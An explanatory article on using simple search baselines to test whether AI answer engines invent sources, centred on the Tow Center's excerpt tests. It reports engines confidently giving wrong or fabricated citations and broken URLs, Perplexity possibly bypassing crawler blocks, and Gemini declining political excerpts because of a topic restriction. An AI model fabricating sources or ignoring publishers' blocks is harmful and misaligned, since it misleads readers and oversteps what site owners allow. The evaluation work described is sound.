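# Using simple search baselines to test whether AI answer engines invent their sources

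## Known-item search, confabulation and retrieval failure

An AI answer engine is a language model product that searches the web and replies in prose with citations. Readers can use the citations to check the prose only if the citations are correct, but answer engines sometimes cite the wrong article or one that doesn't exist. Attribution means naming the source of a passage or claim, which for a news story includes the article, publisher, date and web address.

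One way to test attribution is to give the engine an excerpt from a published article and ask for the source, as the Tow Center for Digital Journalism did with eight AI search tools in 2025. When the engine fails, the article may no longer be online or the excerpt may be too generic to trace, and in those cases the tester learns little about the engine. The tester therefore also runs every excerpt through a baseline, a fixed and simple search procedure, and focuses mainly on the excerpts whose source the baseline finds.

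### The steps of an answer engine

An answer engine works in roughly six steps. It decides whether to search, writes a query, receives a list of results, opens some of the pages, writes the answer and attaches citations. The middle steps can repeat. According to Anthropic's documentation for its web search tool, the model decides from the prompt when to search, the surrounding software runs the searches and returns the results, possibly several times within one request, and the final reply cites sources. OpenAI's tool logs searches, page openings and searches within a page as separate actions, so a developer can follow part of the process. The log usually includes the queries, and the answer's text has the cited URLs attached as annotations.

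Researchers call the general design retrieval-augmented generation. *The 34th Text REtrieval Conference* (Soboroff and Awad, 2026) describes its output as generated text with citations to documents that are "presumably the sources for the output". The word "presumably" matters because a system can retrieve and cite a page without having taken the sentence from it.

A search can also return a document that the model never reads. Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026), in *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini*, built a search agent that separately records the documents a search returned, those whose excerpts the model previewed, those it opened and those it cited. They ran it on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 research questions over a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the model, the searches returned 94.7% of the documents needed as evidence, the model previewed 73.6%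 of them, and it opened or cited 58.9%. Many returned documents were never shown to the model, since one search could bring back 1,000 documents and show excerpts from five. GPT-5.5 answered 83.1% of the questions correctly. With Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, the searches returned almost the same share of the evidence, 94.1%, but the model answered only 54.8% of the questions correctly. Some of that difference arose between search and answer, since Haiku previewed only 58.2% of the evidence. A tester who sees only a wrong answer therefore cannot tell whether the search missed the evidence or the model failed to use what the search returned.

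### Known-item search

The search half of the problem has long been called known-item search. The term is used at TREC, the Text REtrieval Conference, an evaluation programme that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run since 1992. TREC's traditional task, ad hoc search, resembles a literature search in a library: many documents may be relevant, and nobody knows in advance which. In known-item search, as Voorhees defines it in *Overview of TREC 2004*, the searcher wants to find again one particular document, or a small set, that they know is in the collection. The system's score depends on the rank at which it retrieves that document. NIST's slides, *Known Item Search Evaluation*, specify that only the target earns a reward, even if the system retrieves related documents.

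Scoring takes less work when each search has one right answer. For an ad hoc search, somebody has to judge which documents are relevant, and Voorhees calculates that judging a full collection of 800,000 documents at 30 seconds each would take more than 6,500 hours for a single topic. In a known-item search, the organisers fix the answer beforehand. Hawking and Craswell (2004), in *The Very Large Collection and Web Tracks*, note that human judges may then only need to spot duplicates of it. The same answer key can also be reused. Kantor and Voorhees (2000), in *The TREC-5 Confusion Track*, used one set of 49 known-item questions on three versions of a 55,600-document collection, one clean and two with scanning errors, to measure how much the errors impaired retrieval.

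The saving is even larger with answer engines. Soboroff and Awad complain that current ways of grading generated prose take a lot of labour and leave nothing reusable, because assessors cannot match a new text against texts they have already judged. Checking an attribution avoids most of this problem, because however wordy the reply, the tester only has to compare a headline, publisher, date and web address with the key. Duplicates remain a nuisance, since a news agency story may appear on dozens of sites.

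Lee, Renear and Smith (2006), in *Known-Item Search*, surveyed how librarians and information scientists use the term "known-item search" and found almost no feature that all the uses share. Hawking and Craswell point out that someone looking for an organisation's home page has often never seen it and only suspects that it exists; they call this suspected item search. The suspicion can be wrong. ISKO's encyclopedia entry *Known item search* gives the example of a "bibliographical ghost", a highly cited paper by the information scientist Gerard Salton that Salton never wrote. Human authors created this ghost without a language model. In an excerpt test, the tester knows the item but the answer engine has only the words of the excerpt, so for the engine this is a suspected item search. The tester therefore has to show that the article exists.

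### Keyword ranking and how to score it

The simplest serious baseline is keyword ranking, and its standard formula is BM25. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) calls BM25 the dominant lexical ranking function in modern search systems. BM25 gives each document points for each query word it contains, then adds up the points.

A matching word adds more to a document's score if it is rare. In a collection of a million documents, a word that occurs in half of them has a weight of about 0.7, while a word that occurs in only ten has a weight of about 11.5. Repeating a word also raises the score, but each repetition adds less than the one before. At a common setting, in a document of average length, one occurrence gives 45% of the word's full weight, two give 63% and ten give 89%. The formula discounts repetitions in long documents, where any word is more likely to recur. It does not account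 for meaning or word order, so a document that uses only the word "doctor" gets no score for the query word "physician".

This makes BM25 weak on paraphrase and strong on copied text. *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?*, a 2026 paper, *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (2026)

 reports how often BM25 puts a correct passage first, as a direct probe of how far word matching alone can solve a benchmark. For QASPER, whose questions people wrote themselves, the figure is 22.7%. The paper welcomes the low number, because it shows that the questions do not give away their answers by shared wording. An excerpt test uses the same probe the other way round and looks for the items on which word matching succeeds. When the queries come from the passages, BM25 does much better against its rivals. In *FormBench* (2026), a patent-search benchmark built that way, it scored 0.375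 on a ranking measure that runs from 0 to 1, and the best untuned embedding model, which compares texts by meaning, scored 0.232. A verbatim excerpt goes one step further, since the query is the passage.

Two measures turn ranks into scores. Success at k is the share of queries for which a correct answer appears among the top k results. Reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the rank of the first correct answer, or 0 if there is none, and its average over all queries is the mean reciprocal rank. Here are two made-up search procedures on the same three excerpts:

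| Excerpt | Rank, procedure A | Reciprocal rank | Rank, procedure B | Reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | not found | 0 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Mean | | 0.42 | | 0.42 |

Both means are 1.25 divided by 3, but A's success at 1 is one third and its success at 5 is two thirds. B always ranks the source in the top five but never first, so its success at 1 is zero and its success at 5 is perfect. This is presumably why NIST's slides also count the targets ranked first and the targets never retrieved. Success at k is the natural choice for picking test items, because the tester only needs to know whether the source came up within the stated rank. Both measures are still in use, and TREC's 2025 guidelines name them for its tip-of-the-tongue track, where people search for something they only half remember.

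### Two kinds of failure

A retrieval failure occurs when the system never obtains the right document, regardless of the answer it then gives. Confabulation concerns the content of the answer, and researchers disagree about how to use the term.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use "confabulation" for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary. They call an answer arbitrary if it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug Sotorasib sometimes gives the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one, under identical instructions. They exclude errors that a model repeats consistently because its training data were wrong, lies in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning. They argue that these have different causes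 and that grouping them all as "hallucination" is unhelpful.

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), in its profile for generative AI, defines confabulation much more broadly. The term covers any false content that a system presents confidently, as well as output that strays from the prompt or contradicts the system's earlier statements. The profile explicitly mentions confabulated citations.

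If an engine cites the same nonexistent article ten times out of ten, it has confabulated by NIST's definition. It probably has not by the definition of Farquhar and colleagues, which requires the answer to be arbitrary. That definition is too narrow for checking sources, since it can exclude an invented source that the engine cites consistently. But NIST's definition would also include an engine that accurately repeats a wrong date from a page it retrieved, which makes it too broad.

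From here on, confabulation means stating a specific source or source detail that nothing retrieved supports, instead of admitting the gap. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* similarly describes a model that answers without the knowledge to support its answer, but here the support must come from the search. A tester can apply this definition to a single reply using the search log, without the repeated sampling needed to test for arbitrariness. The drawback, which Farquhar and colleagues warn about, is that it groups random guesses with firmly learned mistakes, although the two may need different fixes.

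Retrieval failure and confabulation can occur separately or together. Take an invented excerpt about reservoir repairs, from an article in an equally invented newspaper, the *Harrow Valley Courier*:

| | Every source detail has support | Some source detail has no support |
|---|---|---|
| Engine obtains the article | It names the article, with the right date and address. | It names the article but gives a date that appears on no page or result it retrieved. |
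| Engine never obtains the article | It replies that it found no source. | It supplies a *Courier* headline, a date and an address that none of its results contained. |

The reply in the lower left cell is an abstention, which means the engine declines to name a source or says it found none. An abstention is a miss but not confabulation, and some wrong names aren't confabulation either. If the searches had returned another newspaper's report of the same repairs, in similar wording, and the engine had named that report, the error would be misattribution, which means naming a real document that is not the source. An engine can also retrieve nothing useful and still name the right article from its training data. The answer key marks that reply correct, and only the log shows that the search didn't contribute to it.

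### What a baseline hit establishes

Suppose now that a plain search for the excerpt returns the *Courier* article in second place. This shows that at least one index holds the article and that the excerpt is specific enough to find it. If an answer engine misses the article, the reason can't be that the source doesn't exist, never went online or can't be traced from the excerpt. A poor query doesn't excuse the failure either, because writing the query is part of the engine's job and the excerpt itself would have been a good query.

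An item that the baseline misses is unqualified, but an answer engine may well find it. The miss may not even be good evidence of what keyword search can do, because the settings matter. Hsu and colleagues found that tuning BM25's settings raised their agent's answer accuracy by 18.0% over the default.

An engine may still have legitimate reasons for missing a source. It may search a different index. Hawking and Craswell explain that a crawler, the program that collects pages for a search engine, can never discover every page, and that the web changes during the weeks a crawl takes. Two indexes will therefore differ, even within one product. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, states that its web search tool keeps separate index data in each region. The engine may also have limited access to the web. A setting in the AWS tool controls whether searches may reach the external web directly, Anthropic's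 tool lets a developer restrict searches to certain domains or cap their number, and a publisher can block a crawler.

The ranking method may differ too. On the *FormBench* collection where BM25 scored 0.375, four commercial embedding models all scored below 0.01, so a search tool built on one of them could give a low rank to a page that keyword search would put near the top. This is a fair defence of the language model, which can only work with the results it gets, but not of the product, whose makers chose the search tool.

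These excuses apply to retrieval failures but not to confabulation, because an engine with the wrong index, a blocked publisher and a poor ranking method can still reply that it found no source.

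## The 2025 test of eight AI search tools on 200 news excerpts

The Tow Center, a research centre at Columbia University's journalism school, ran its excerpt test in February 2025. Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar (2025) announced it on 5 March in *Tow Center's Latest Report on AI Search Engines*, and Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* gives the method and the numbers. The two researchers' method of choosing items is worth copying, but their grading needs improvement because it doesn't separate invented sources from other mistakes. Their scores are for products as they were in early 2025.

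### Design

Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar picked 20 news publishers, including some that had licensing deals with AI companies, some that were suing them, and some that blocked their crawlers. They drew ten articles at random from each publisher and selected an excerpt from each article by hand. They chose only excerpts for which a Google search returned the original article within the first three results. Each of the 200 excerpts is therefore a qualified item, meaning a test item whose source the baseline returns within a stated rank.

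They put every excerpt to eight tools, 1,600 queries in all: ChatGPT Search, Perplexity, the paid Perplexity Pro, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, DeepSeek Search, and xAI's Grok 2 and Grok 3. The newsletter post *AI search engines are mostly wrong* reproduces the prompt, a single sentence asking for the headline, original publisher, publication date and URL. The researchers then checked by hand whether each reply had the right article, publisher and URL. They asked for the date but did not grade it, so a reply with an invented date could still earn the top label. There were six labels:

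| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Correct | Article, publisher and URL are all right. |
| Correct but Incomplete | Some of the three are right and the rest are missing. |
| Partially Incorrect | Some are right and others are wrong. |
| Completely Incorrect | All three are wrong or missing. |
| Not Provided | The reply gives no information. |
| Crawler Blocked | The publisher's robots.txt file disallows the tool's crawler. |

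A robots.txt file is a notice listing the crawlers that a website's owner wants to stay out. The label "Crawler Blocked" therefore describes the publisher, while the other five labels describe the reply, so one reply can fit two labels. For example, Perplexity Pro correctly identified nearly a third of the 90 excerpts from publishers that blocked its crawler. Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar don't explain which label they gave those replies. A new test could avoid this problem by using a separate column to record whether the publisher blocked the crawler.

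The Tow Center had first tried the method on ChatGPT alone. Columbia Journalism Review's *How ChatGPT Search (Mis)represents Publisher Content* (2024) reports that test, which also used ten quotes from each of 20 publishers. The source of each quote appeared among the top three results on Google or Bing. ChatGPT gave 153 partly or entirely wrong answers out of 200 and showed doubt in only seven replies. It gave fewer wrong answers in the 2025 test (134), but that isn't good evidence of improvement, because the Tow Center graded publisher, date and URL in 2024 and didn't grade the date in 2025.

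### Scores

Together the eight tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Perplexity was wrong on 37% and Grok 3 on 94%. Of Grok 3's 200 citations, 154 led to error pages. Gemini gave a completely correct reply only once, and DeepSeek credited the wrong source 115 times out of 200.

The tools seldom warned the user. ChatGPT never declined to answer, and it signalled a lack of confidence in only 15 of its 200 replies. Even if all 15 of those replies were wrong, at least 119 of its 134 wrong answers came without any sign of doubt. Copilot behaved very differently and declined more often than it answered. TechSpot published more detailed results for these two tools. The ChatGPT counts below are approximate, since they come from rounded percentages:

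| Result, out of 200 queries | ChatGPT | Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Completely correct | 56 | 16 |
| Partly correct | 30 | 14 |
| Completely incorrect | 114 | 66 |
| Declined | 0 | 104 |

Copilot did better than ChatGPT across all queries but worse on the queries each tool answered. It was completely wrong on 33% of all queries, against 57% for ChatGPT, but it answered only 96 queries and was completely wrong on 69% of those. Declining to answer prevented some errors. But if Copilot had declined mainly when it lacked the source, its remaining answers should have been fairly good, yet only 17% of them were completely correct.

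Judging from the table, the published error rates probably include "Partially Incorrect" replies, in which the tool got at least one of the three details right. ChatGPT had 134 wrong answers but only 114 completely incorrect ones.

### Why the paid tools were both more right and more wrong

Perplexity Pro cost $20 a month and Grok 3 cost $40. Both identified more excerpts correctly than their free counterparts, Perplexity and Grok 2, but also had higher error rates. Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar call this a paradox and attribute it mainly to the paid tools' tendency to give a definite wrong answer instead of declining to answer.

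The arithmetic is simple once declined queries have their own column. Here are two made-up tools:

| Out of 200 queries | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free version | 80 | 60 | 60 |
| Paid version | 90 | 90 | 20 |

The paid version answers 40 queries that the free version declines, getting ten right and 30 wrong. Accuracy on answered queries is 57% for the free version and 50% for the paid one. With these numbers, the paid version is better only if the benefit of a right source is more than three times the harm of a wrong one. That may well be true for a reader who checks every link, but it probably isn't for someone who pastes citations straight into an article.

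The paid version looks better if the tester reports only correct answers and worse if the tester reports only errors. TechSpot describes the gain in correct answers as slight, and with one run per excerpt, a slight gain could be due to chance.

### Wrong answers and invented sources

Some coverage presented the test's error rates as rates of invented sources. Gizmodo reported in a headline that AI search engines invent sources for about 60% of queries. Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of the same results, presents Grok 3's 94% error rate as a "hallucination rate".

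The labels don't support either reading. A reply is labeled "Completely Incorrect" whether it names a real article from the wrong newspaper, supplies a headline and address that don't exist, or names only a publisher, the wrong one, and leaves the rest blank. Only the reply with the made-up headline clearly invents a source. The reply that names a real article is a misattribution, like one in the 2024 test, where ChatGPT said a letter to the *Orlando Sentinel* came from a real *Time* article published ten days earlier.

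Replies outside the "Completely Incorrect" label also contained inventions. Grok often named the right article but gave a fabricated URL, which would make the reply "Partially Incorrect". The 154 error pages cannot all be counted as inventions, because Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar describe such links as "fabricated or broken" and a real page can disappear. The number of invented sources in the 1,600 replies is therefore unknown, though it is certainly above zero and may be high for Grok 3.

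Confabulation, as defined earlier, also depends on what the tool retrieved, but the researchers saw only the replies and could not be sure that a tool had searched. In Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026), the Tow Center describes ChatGPT denying the capture of the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro when *Wired* asked about it within hours of it happening. Two days after the event, the Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question, and it searched the web and answered correctly. The Tow Center concludes that chatbots decide inconsistently when to search. A tool that skipped the search in the 2025 test would have received the same label as one that searched and found nothing.

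"Not Provided" has a similar weakness. Gemini declined some excerpts because they appeared to concern politics, even when the publisher allowed its crawler, and replied that it couldn't currently help with elections and political figures. These refusals come from a restriction on topics and don't show whether Gemini could find the article. A tester who wants to reward honest abstention should count them separately.

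### The baseline's perfect score

Google scored 100% on the 200 excerpts because the researchers chose only excerpts that Google could trace. The result doesn't show that Google can trace every news excerpt, and the gap between 100% and an AI tool's score isn't a fair measure of how much better Google is. Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar don't report how many excerpts Google failed to trace, and an AI tool might have found the sources of some of those.

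The selection does support the study's narrower claim that a traditional search engine can do this task easily. That is true for these excerpts because they were chosen to meet that condition.

The Tow Center's data repository for its 2024 test, *Evaluating OpenAI Search Functionality*, lists each source article's rank on Google and Bing and links to each ChatGPT conversation. Later researchers can use the ranks to check whether the result changes under a stricter rule, such as keeping only the quotes whose source ranked first.

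### Blocked crawlers

The most serious objection to treating every miss as the tool's fault is that a publisher may allow Google's search crawler and block the others. Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar anticipated this and did not expect the tools to answer every query correctly, especially given the crawler restrictions. They did expect the tools to decline or express uncertainty when they couldn't determine the answer.

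Blocking can't explain most of the errors in the 2024 test, because only 40 of the 200 quotes came from publishers that blocked ChatGPT's search crawler. Even if ChatGPT got all 40 wrong, it also got 113 of the other 160 wrong, or 71%.

In the 2025 test, a tool's permission to crawl a publisher's site was only loosely related to how accurately it identified that publisher's articles. None of the 20 publishers blocked Copilot, which shares its crawler with Microsoft's Bing search engine, but Copilot declined more queries than any other tool. Ten of the publishers allowed Gemini's crawler, which should have given it access to about 100 excerpts, but it got only one completely right. The free version of Perplexity identified all ten excerpts from paywalled *National Geographic* articles, although the magazine blocked its crawler. Perplexity may have ignored the block, as the researchers suggest,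 or it may have found the text quoted elsewhere.

Some of this mismatch may come from how the researchers measured access. They read each publisher's robots.txt file, but they couldn't see whether the publisher also used a commercial blocking service such as Cloudflare's. For DeepSeek and the two Grok versions, they couldn't determine even the robots.txt status, because those crawlers' names are not public. A new test would do better to check directly whether the tool can open the page, for example by giving it the URL in a separate session.

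### One run per query

The test ran each excerpt through each tool once. Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar warn that running the same prompts again would probably produce different outputs, as happened in the 2024 test. In that test, ChatGPT first attributed a *Washington Post* quote to the *New York Times*, with the wrong date and no link. When asked again, it named the right article and date and gave a working link.

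Random variation partly averages out over 200 excerpts, so Perplexity's 37% has a margin of error of roughly 7 percentage points either way. The true margin is probably wider, because excerpts from the same publisher tend to have similar results. Even so, the gap between 37% and 94% is far too large to be due to chance.

Results for single publishers are much less reliable because each tool was tested on only ten excerpts per publisher. ChatGPT identified one of ten excerpts from the *San Francisco Chronicle*, whose owner, Hearst, had a partnership with OpenAI. That result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. A few failures are enough to support the researchers' conclusion that licensing deals did not guarantee accurate citation, but ten excerpts per publisher are too few to show whether the deals helped at all.

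A single run also can't distinguish a tool that always fails on the same half of the excerpts from one that fails half the time on every excerpt, because both would score about 50%. The difference matters to users, who can sometimes get a correct answer from the second tool by asking again. It also matters to testers who prefer Farquhar and colleagues' narrower definition of confabulation.

### Replies from the companies

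OpenAI called the 2024 test "an atypical test of our product" and said that misattribution was hard to address without the data and methodology, which it accused the Tow Center of withholding. According to Columbia Journalism Review, the Tow Center had described its methodology and observations to OpenAI but had not shared the data before publication.

The complaint about the data was reasonable at the time, but the Tow Center later released the data, which largely resolved it. The complaint that the test was atypical has some merit. Few people paste a paragraph into a chatbot and ask for its bibliographic details, so the 60% figure is a poor estimate of how often citations are wrong in everyday use. Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar concede that their design may not reflect typical behaviour, but they wanted to test the tools on an easy task with a known answer, which typical questions rarely provide.

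The researchers contacted all the companies involved in the 2025 test. OpenAI sent a statement almost identical to its earlier one, and Microsoft said that it respects robots.txt. Neither addressed the specific findings, and the other companies didn't respond. Nolan (2025) reports in *AI search engines are confidently wrong more than half the time* that xAI, OpenAI, Google and Perplexity also didn't immediately respond to *Fortune*, though the magazine had asked outside US working hours.

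### Later tests

Later in 2025, the Tow Center applied the same idea to photographs. For *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2025), it asked seven chatbots for the location, date and photographer of ten news pictures, details that a fact-checker could find fairly quickly with a reverse image search. Only 14 of 280 answers got all three right. The newest model, GPT-5, did best, with just over a quarter of its answers fully correct. The chatbots are at a greater disadvantage against this baseline than against the one for excerpts. A chatbot can search for an excerpt directly, but most of them handled a picture by describing it in words and searching for the description, so they lacked the image matching that makes the task easy for a person.

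No one appears to have published a repeat of the excerpt test on 2026 models. In *AI Versus Accuracy?* (Columbia Journalism Review, February 2026), Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar still cite their earlier experiment as evidence of misattributed quotes and fabricated links. The closest recent studies tested other things. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) examined whether four models credit Canadian newsrooms for their reporting. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots factual questions based on same-day BBC stories and accepted a right answer from any source, so a chatbot could score well without finding the BBC article.

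*The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) cites the 2024 and 2025 results as evidence of significant problems with AI search. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) repeats the 2025 scores and adds that they "have not improved", but the studies it cites as support tested other tasks. Without a rerun, nobody knows whether the scores on this task have improved.

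## Choosing items that a plain search finds

A tester rerunning the excerpt test could keep the Tow Center's top-three rule, but choose excerpts by a written rule and keep a record of those that fail the top-three rule. The tester could then also measure how often plain search succeeds.

### Drawing the articles

The tester needs a complete list to sample from, such as every article that 25 named newspapers published between two dates. Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, built such a list of startup companies' websites. They saved one version of a public company directory, removed entries by stated criteria, and drew 600 of the remaining 2,752 sites at random, using a fixed seed so that anyone could repeat the draw. They also divided the list into 12 groups and sampled each in proportion to its size. If a news sample were proportional, a newspaper that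 publishes hundreds of articles a day would fill much of it. Sampling equal numbers per newspaper makes publishers easier to compare, but it gives a small newspaper as much weight as a large one in the overall score.

An article's age affects how to interpret an engine's answer. This morning's article may be in one company's index and not yet in another's, so a miss may only reflect a slow crawler. With an old article, the model may have learned the text in training and may name the source without finding it. Models mix knowledge from training with search results. In *Navigating the Shift*, Chen, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rank well-known products using search excerpts, and on average 16% of the names in its rankings appeared in none of the excerpts.

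The tester can reasonably use articles published after the latest training cutoff among the tested models and up to two or three weeks before the test. If the cutoffs are too recent for that, the tester can sample older and newer articles separately and compare the scores. Older articles may also favour the baseline. For queries about cars, Chen and colleagues found that the pages cited by three answer engines had median ages of 148 to 217 days, against 493 days for Google's results. That comparison is rough, since they could date only 44% of Google's pages, and people who ask for the best car usually want recent pages.

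### Cutting the excerpts

The excerpt rule should produce the same excerpt from an article no matter who applies it. One workable rule is to start at the fourth paragraph, take the first sentence of at least 20 words that contains no quoted speech, and add the next sentence if the excerpt is still under 30 words. The rule skips quoted speech because several newspapers may print the same words from one press conference, which leaves no single right source. News agency text has the same problem. The rule also skips the opening paragraphs because other sites often reproduce them.

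Longer excerpts contain more rare words and are more likely to be unique, but a search engine may ignore the end of a very long query. A pilot using excerpts of 15, 30 and 60 words from 20 articles outside the sample would show where extra length stops helping.

Picking the most striking sentence in each article makes plain search look better than it is. Testers don't need to screen for distinctive excerpts, because the baseline will fail on generic ones anyway. Replacing failed excerpts causes a similar bias. If plain search finds the source of 80% of excerpts and tries are independent, allowing a second excerpt from the same article means 96% of articles will qualify, and allowing a third raises the figure above 99%. Real tries aren't independent, because an article missing from the index fails every time, but replacements still inflate the result. Each article should therefore get one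 excerpt and one try.

The query could also be the article's exact title or a paraphrase. The title is easy to search for, but it gives the engine one of the details it is supposed to return. A paraphrase is closer to what people remember of an article, but a poor paraphrase may cause a miss, and keyword ranking handles changed wording badly. Verbatim text is the best choice for the main items, and paraphrases can form a separate, deliberately harder set.

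### Choosing the baseline

The baseline should search the same material as the answer engine. Commercial products search the live web, so a live search engine is the natural baseline. A BM25 search over a saved collection of 100,000 articles would show only that an excerpt is easy to distinguish from the others in that collection, and some of the pages may have gone offline since they were saved.

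A saved collection is better for testing a language model whose search tool the tester controls. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), the benchmark that Hsu and colleagues used, has such a collection and compares BM25 with newer search methods on the same documents. Since the collection never changes, other researchers can repeat the searches exactly. BM25 is also a competitive baseline in this setting. In *SAGE* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, it clearly outperformed newer retrievers on short-form questions, even when the agent wrote its queries in natural language.

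A tester who uses live search must also decide whether to use one engine or two. Grossman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, compared Google's and Bing's results for 100 queries, using a similarity score from 0 to 1 that gives the top ranks the most weight. The two engines scored 0.14, while two identical Google searches scored 0.86. Google and Bing would probably agree more when the query is a verbatim excerpt, which has one best answer, but a second engine could still change which items qualify.

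The effect depends on how the tester combines the search engines. The Tow Center's 2024 test accepted a quote if either Google or Bing found it, which lets in more items but gives plain search two chances where the answer engine gets one. Requiring both search engines to find the article leaves fewer items but gives better evidence that the article is widely indexed. The simplest method is to select items with one search engine and record the article's rank in the other for comparison.

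The main options are to require that the source rank first or in the top three. Requiring first place is stricter, and a source in first place is less likely to drop out of the qualifying range if the results shift slightly. But this rule excludes articles outranked by a reprint on another site, which happens often enough in news to matter. In Columbia Journalism Review's account of the 2025 test, Perplexity Pro cited reprints for three of the ten *Texas Tribune* excerpts. A top-three rule keeps articles outranked by only one or two reprints. If the tester logs the exact rank, readers can apply the stricter rule themselves.

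### Weak baselines in retrieval research

Researchers who build search systems have often compared them with weak baselines. In *Improvements That Don't Add Up* (2009), Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues reviewed a decade of papers with results on TREC's test collections. The baselines often scored below the median of the original TREC entries, so a new method could beat its baseline and still be mediocre. In *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues add that Terrier, a publicly available search system, beat all but four of the results published on one collection since Terrier's release in 2005.

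Researchers continued to use weak baselines. In *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2019) found that a third of 109 papers using a single TREC collection had a baseline below the TREC median. In *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines*, Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues (2016) found that a significant gain over a weak baseline did not reliably predict a gain over a strong one. They also corrected a common misreading of the 2009 review, whose graphs combined experiments with short and long queries. In the short-query experiments alone, researchers had beaten the best TREC score several times. An excerpt test calls for the same caution, so the baseline and the answer engine should receive the same excerpt.

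Weak baselines are still a problem with current models. In an earlier test on BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5 paired with BM25 answered 58.3% of the questions correctly. Hsu and colleagues reached 74.6% with the same model and ranking formula, using better settings, a longer list of results and separate tools for browsing and reading. The settings mattered because BM25's defaults suit short passages, while half the documents in that collection are about 2,000 tokens (word fragments) or longer. Most news articles are shorter, so the defaults may work well for them, but the tester should check this on pilot excerpts.

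A weak baseline can make an answer engine look better than it is in an excerpt test, just as it makes new methods look better in retrieval papers. Suppose a competent search would find 80% of the sources but a badly configured one finds only 50%. An answer engine that finds 60% then appears to beat plain search. The weak baseline also excludes many fair items and leaves mostly the easiest ones.

A baseline can also be too elaborate. If the tester rewords each failed query until the source appears, the tester can't claim that a plain search finds it. The baseline should be competent but simple, which for live search means pasting in one query once.

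The tester should also choose the baseline search before seeing any results. Otherwise, someone who tries two engines, with and without quotation marks, can report whichever version gives the largest gap. Mehri and colleagues recorded a cryptographic hash of their method document before collecting the main data. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. They concede that outsiders cannot check the version of the document used for the first hash. Depositing the document in a public registry avoids this problem.

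### Running the search and keeping a log

Google often places an AI answer, called an AI Overview, above its ordinary ranked links, the organic results. Grossman and colleagues found one on 51.5% of a representative set of real users' queries in December 2025, and longer queries were more likely to get one. The tester should count only organic results as hits, because counting links in the AI Overview would make the baseline an answer engine too. Google's "Web" tab hides the AI Overview. Adding "-AI" to the query also hides it, but this changes the query.

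Small changes can alter the organic results too. Two identical Google searches from the same place and type of device returned lists that shared 78% of their combined sources. The overlap was 76% when the location differed and 69% when one search came from a phone and the other from a desktop computer. Edits as small as adding a question mark or writing "what's" for "what is" lowered the similarity score from 0.86 to 0.74. The tester should therefore keep the device, location and exact query string the same, including any quotation marks around the excerpt.

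A log entry for the invented *Harrow Valley Courier* article on reservoir repairs could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Query | 34-word excerpt, pasted without quotation marks |
| Time and place | 12 October 2026, 10:15, Leeds |
| Device and account | Desktop browser, signed out |
| Organic results | Addresses of the first ten, in order, with a saved copy of the page |
| Rank of the source | 2 |
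| Known copies | Rank 1, a reprint on a news portal |
| AI Overview | Present, not counted |
| Outcome | Qualifies at the top three |

The tester should run the search as close in time as possible to the answer engine's run. A second search after the run shows whether the source has since dropped out of the results. The first search still decides whether an item qualifies, but the tester can flag items that fail the second search and check whether the test's findings change without them.

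Automated collection seems acceptable. Grossman and colleagues compared Google results fetched by a commercial service with results from manual searches in a signed-in browser. The similarity score was 0.79, almost the same as the 0.81 between two automated runs.

### A running example

Suppose a tester draws ten articles from each of 25 newspapers, the *Courier* among them, and cuts one excerpt from each, which makes 250 excerpts. The baseline is one Google search per excerpt, and an item qualifies if the source is among the top three organic results. These invented results will serve as the running example:

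| Rank of the source | Excerpts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 160 |
| 2 or 3 | 40 |
| 4 to 10 | 15 |
| Not in the first ten | 35 |

Plain search returns the source in its top three results for 200 of the 250 excerpts, so its success at 3 is 80%. If the source had to rank first, 160 excerpts would qualify, or 64%. The *Courier* excerpt is one of the 40 that qualify only under the top-three rule.

The tester gives the answer engine all 250 excerpts, including the 50 that didn't qualify, because those are needed later for a fair comparison with plain search. The tester can also use the log to see why searches failed. If a source ranked seventh behind six reprints, the excerpt was distinctive but widely copied. If the source is missing, the tester can search for its exact title to check whether Google has indexed the page. The tester records this extra search in the notes, but it doesn't qualify the item.

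### Pages that one crawler may read and another may not

Google may index an article that another company's crawler cannot read. The low overlap between the sites AI engines cite and Google's results is weak evidence of this. Chen and colleagues found that the sites GPT-4o cited overlapped with those in Google's top ten by only 4% on average, and Perplexity's by 15%. But their queries asked for rankings of consumer products, which hundreds of pages could provide, so two engines could share an index and still cite different sites.

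Grossman and colleagues identified 21 popular publishers, including the BBC, Reuters and the *New York Times*, that appeared repeatedly in Google's results but that Gemini never cited. All of them block Google-Extended, the robots.txt name that controls whether Gemini may use a site's pages. A BBC excerpt could therefore pass a Google baseline even though Gemini had no permission to use the article.

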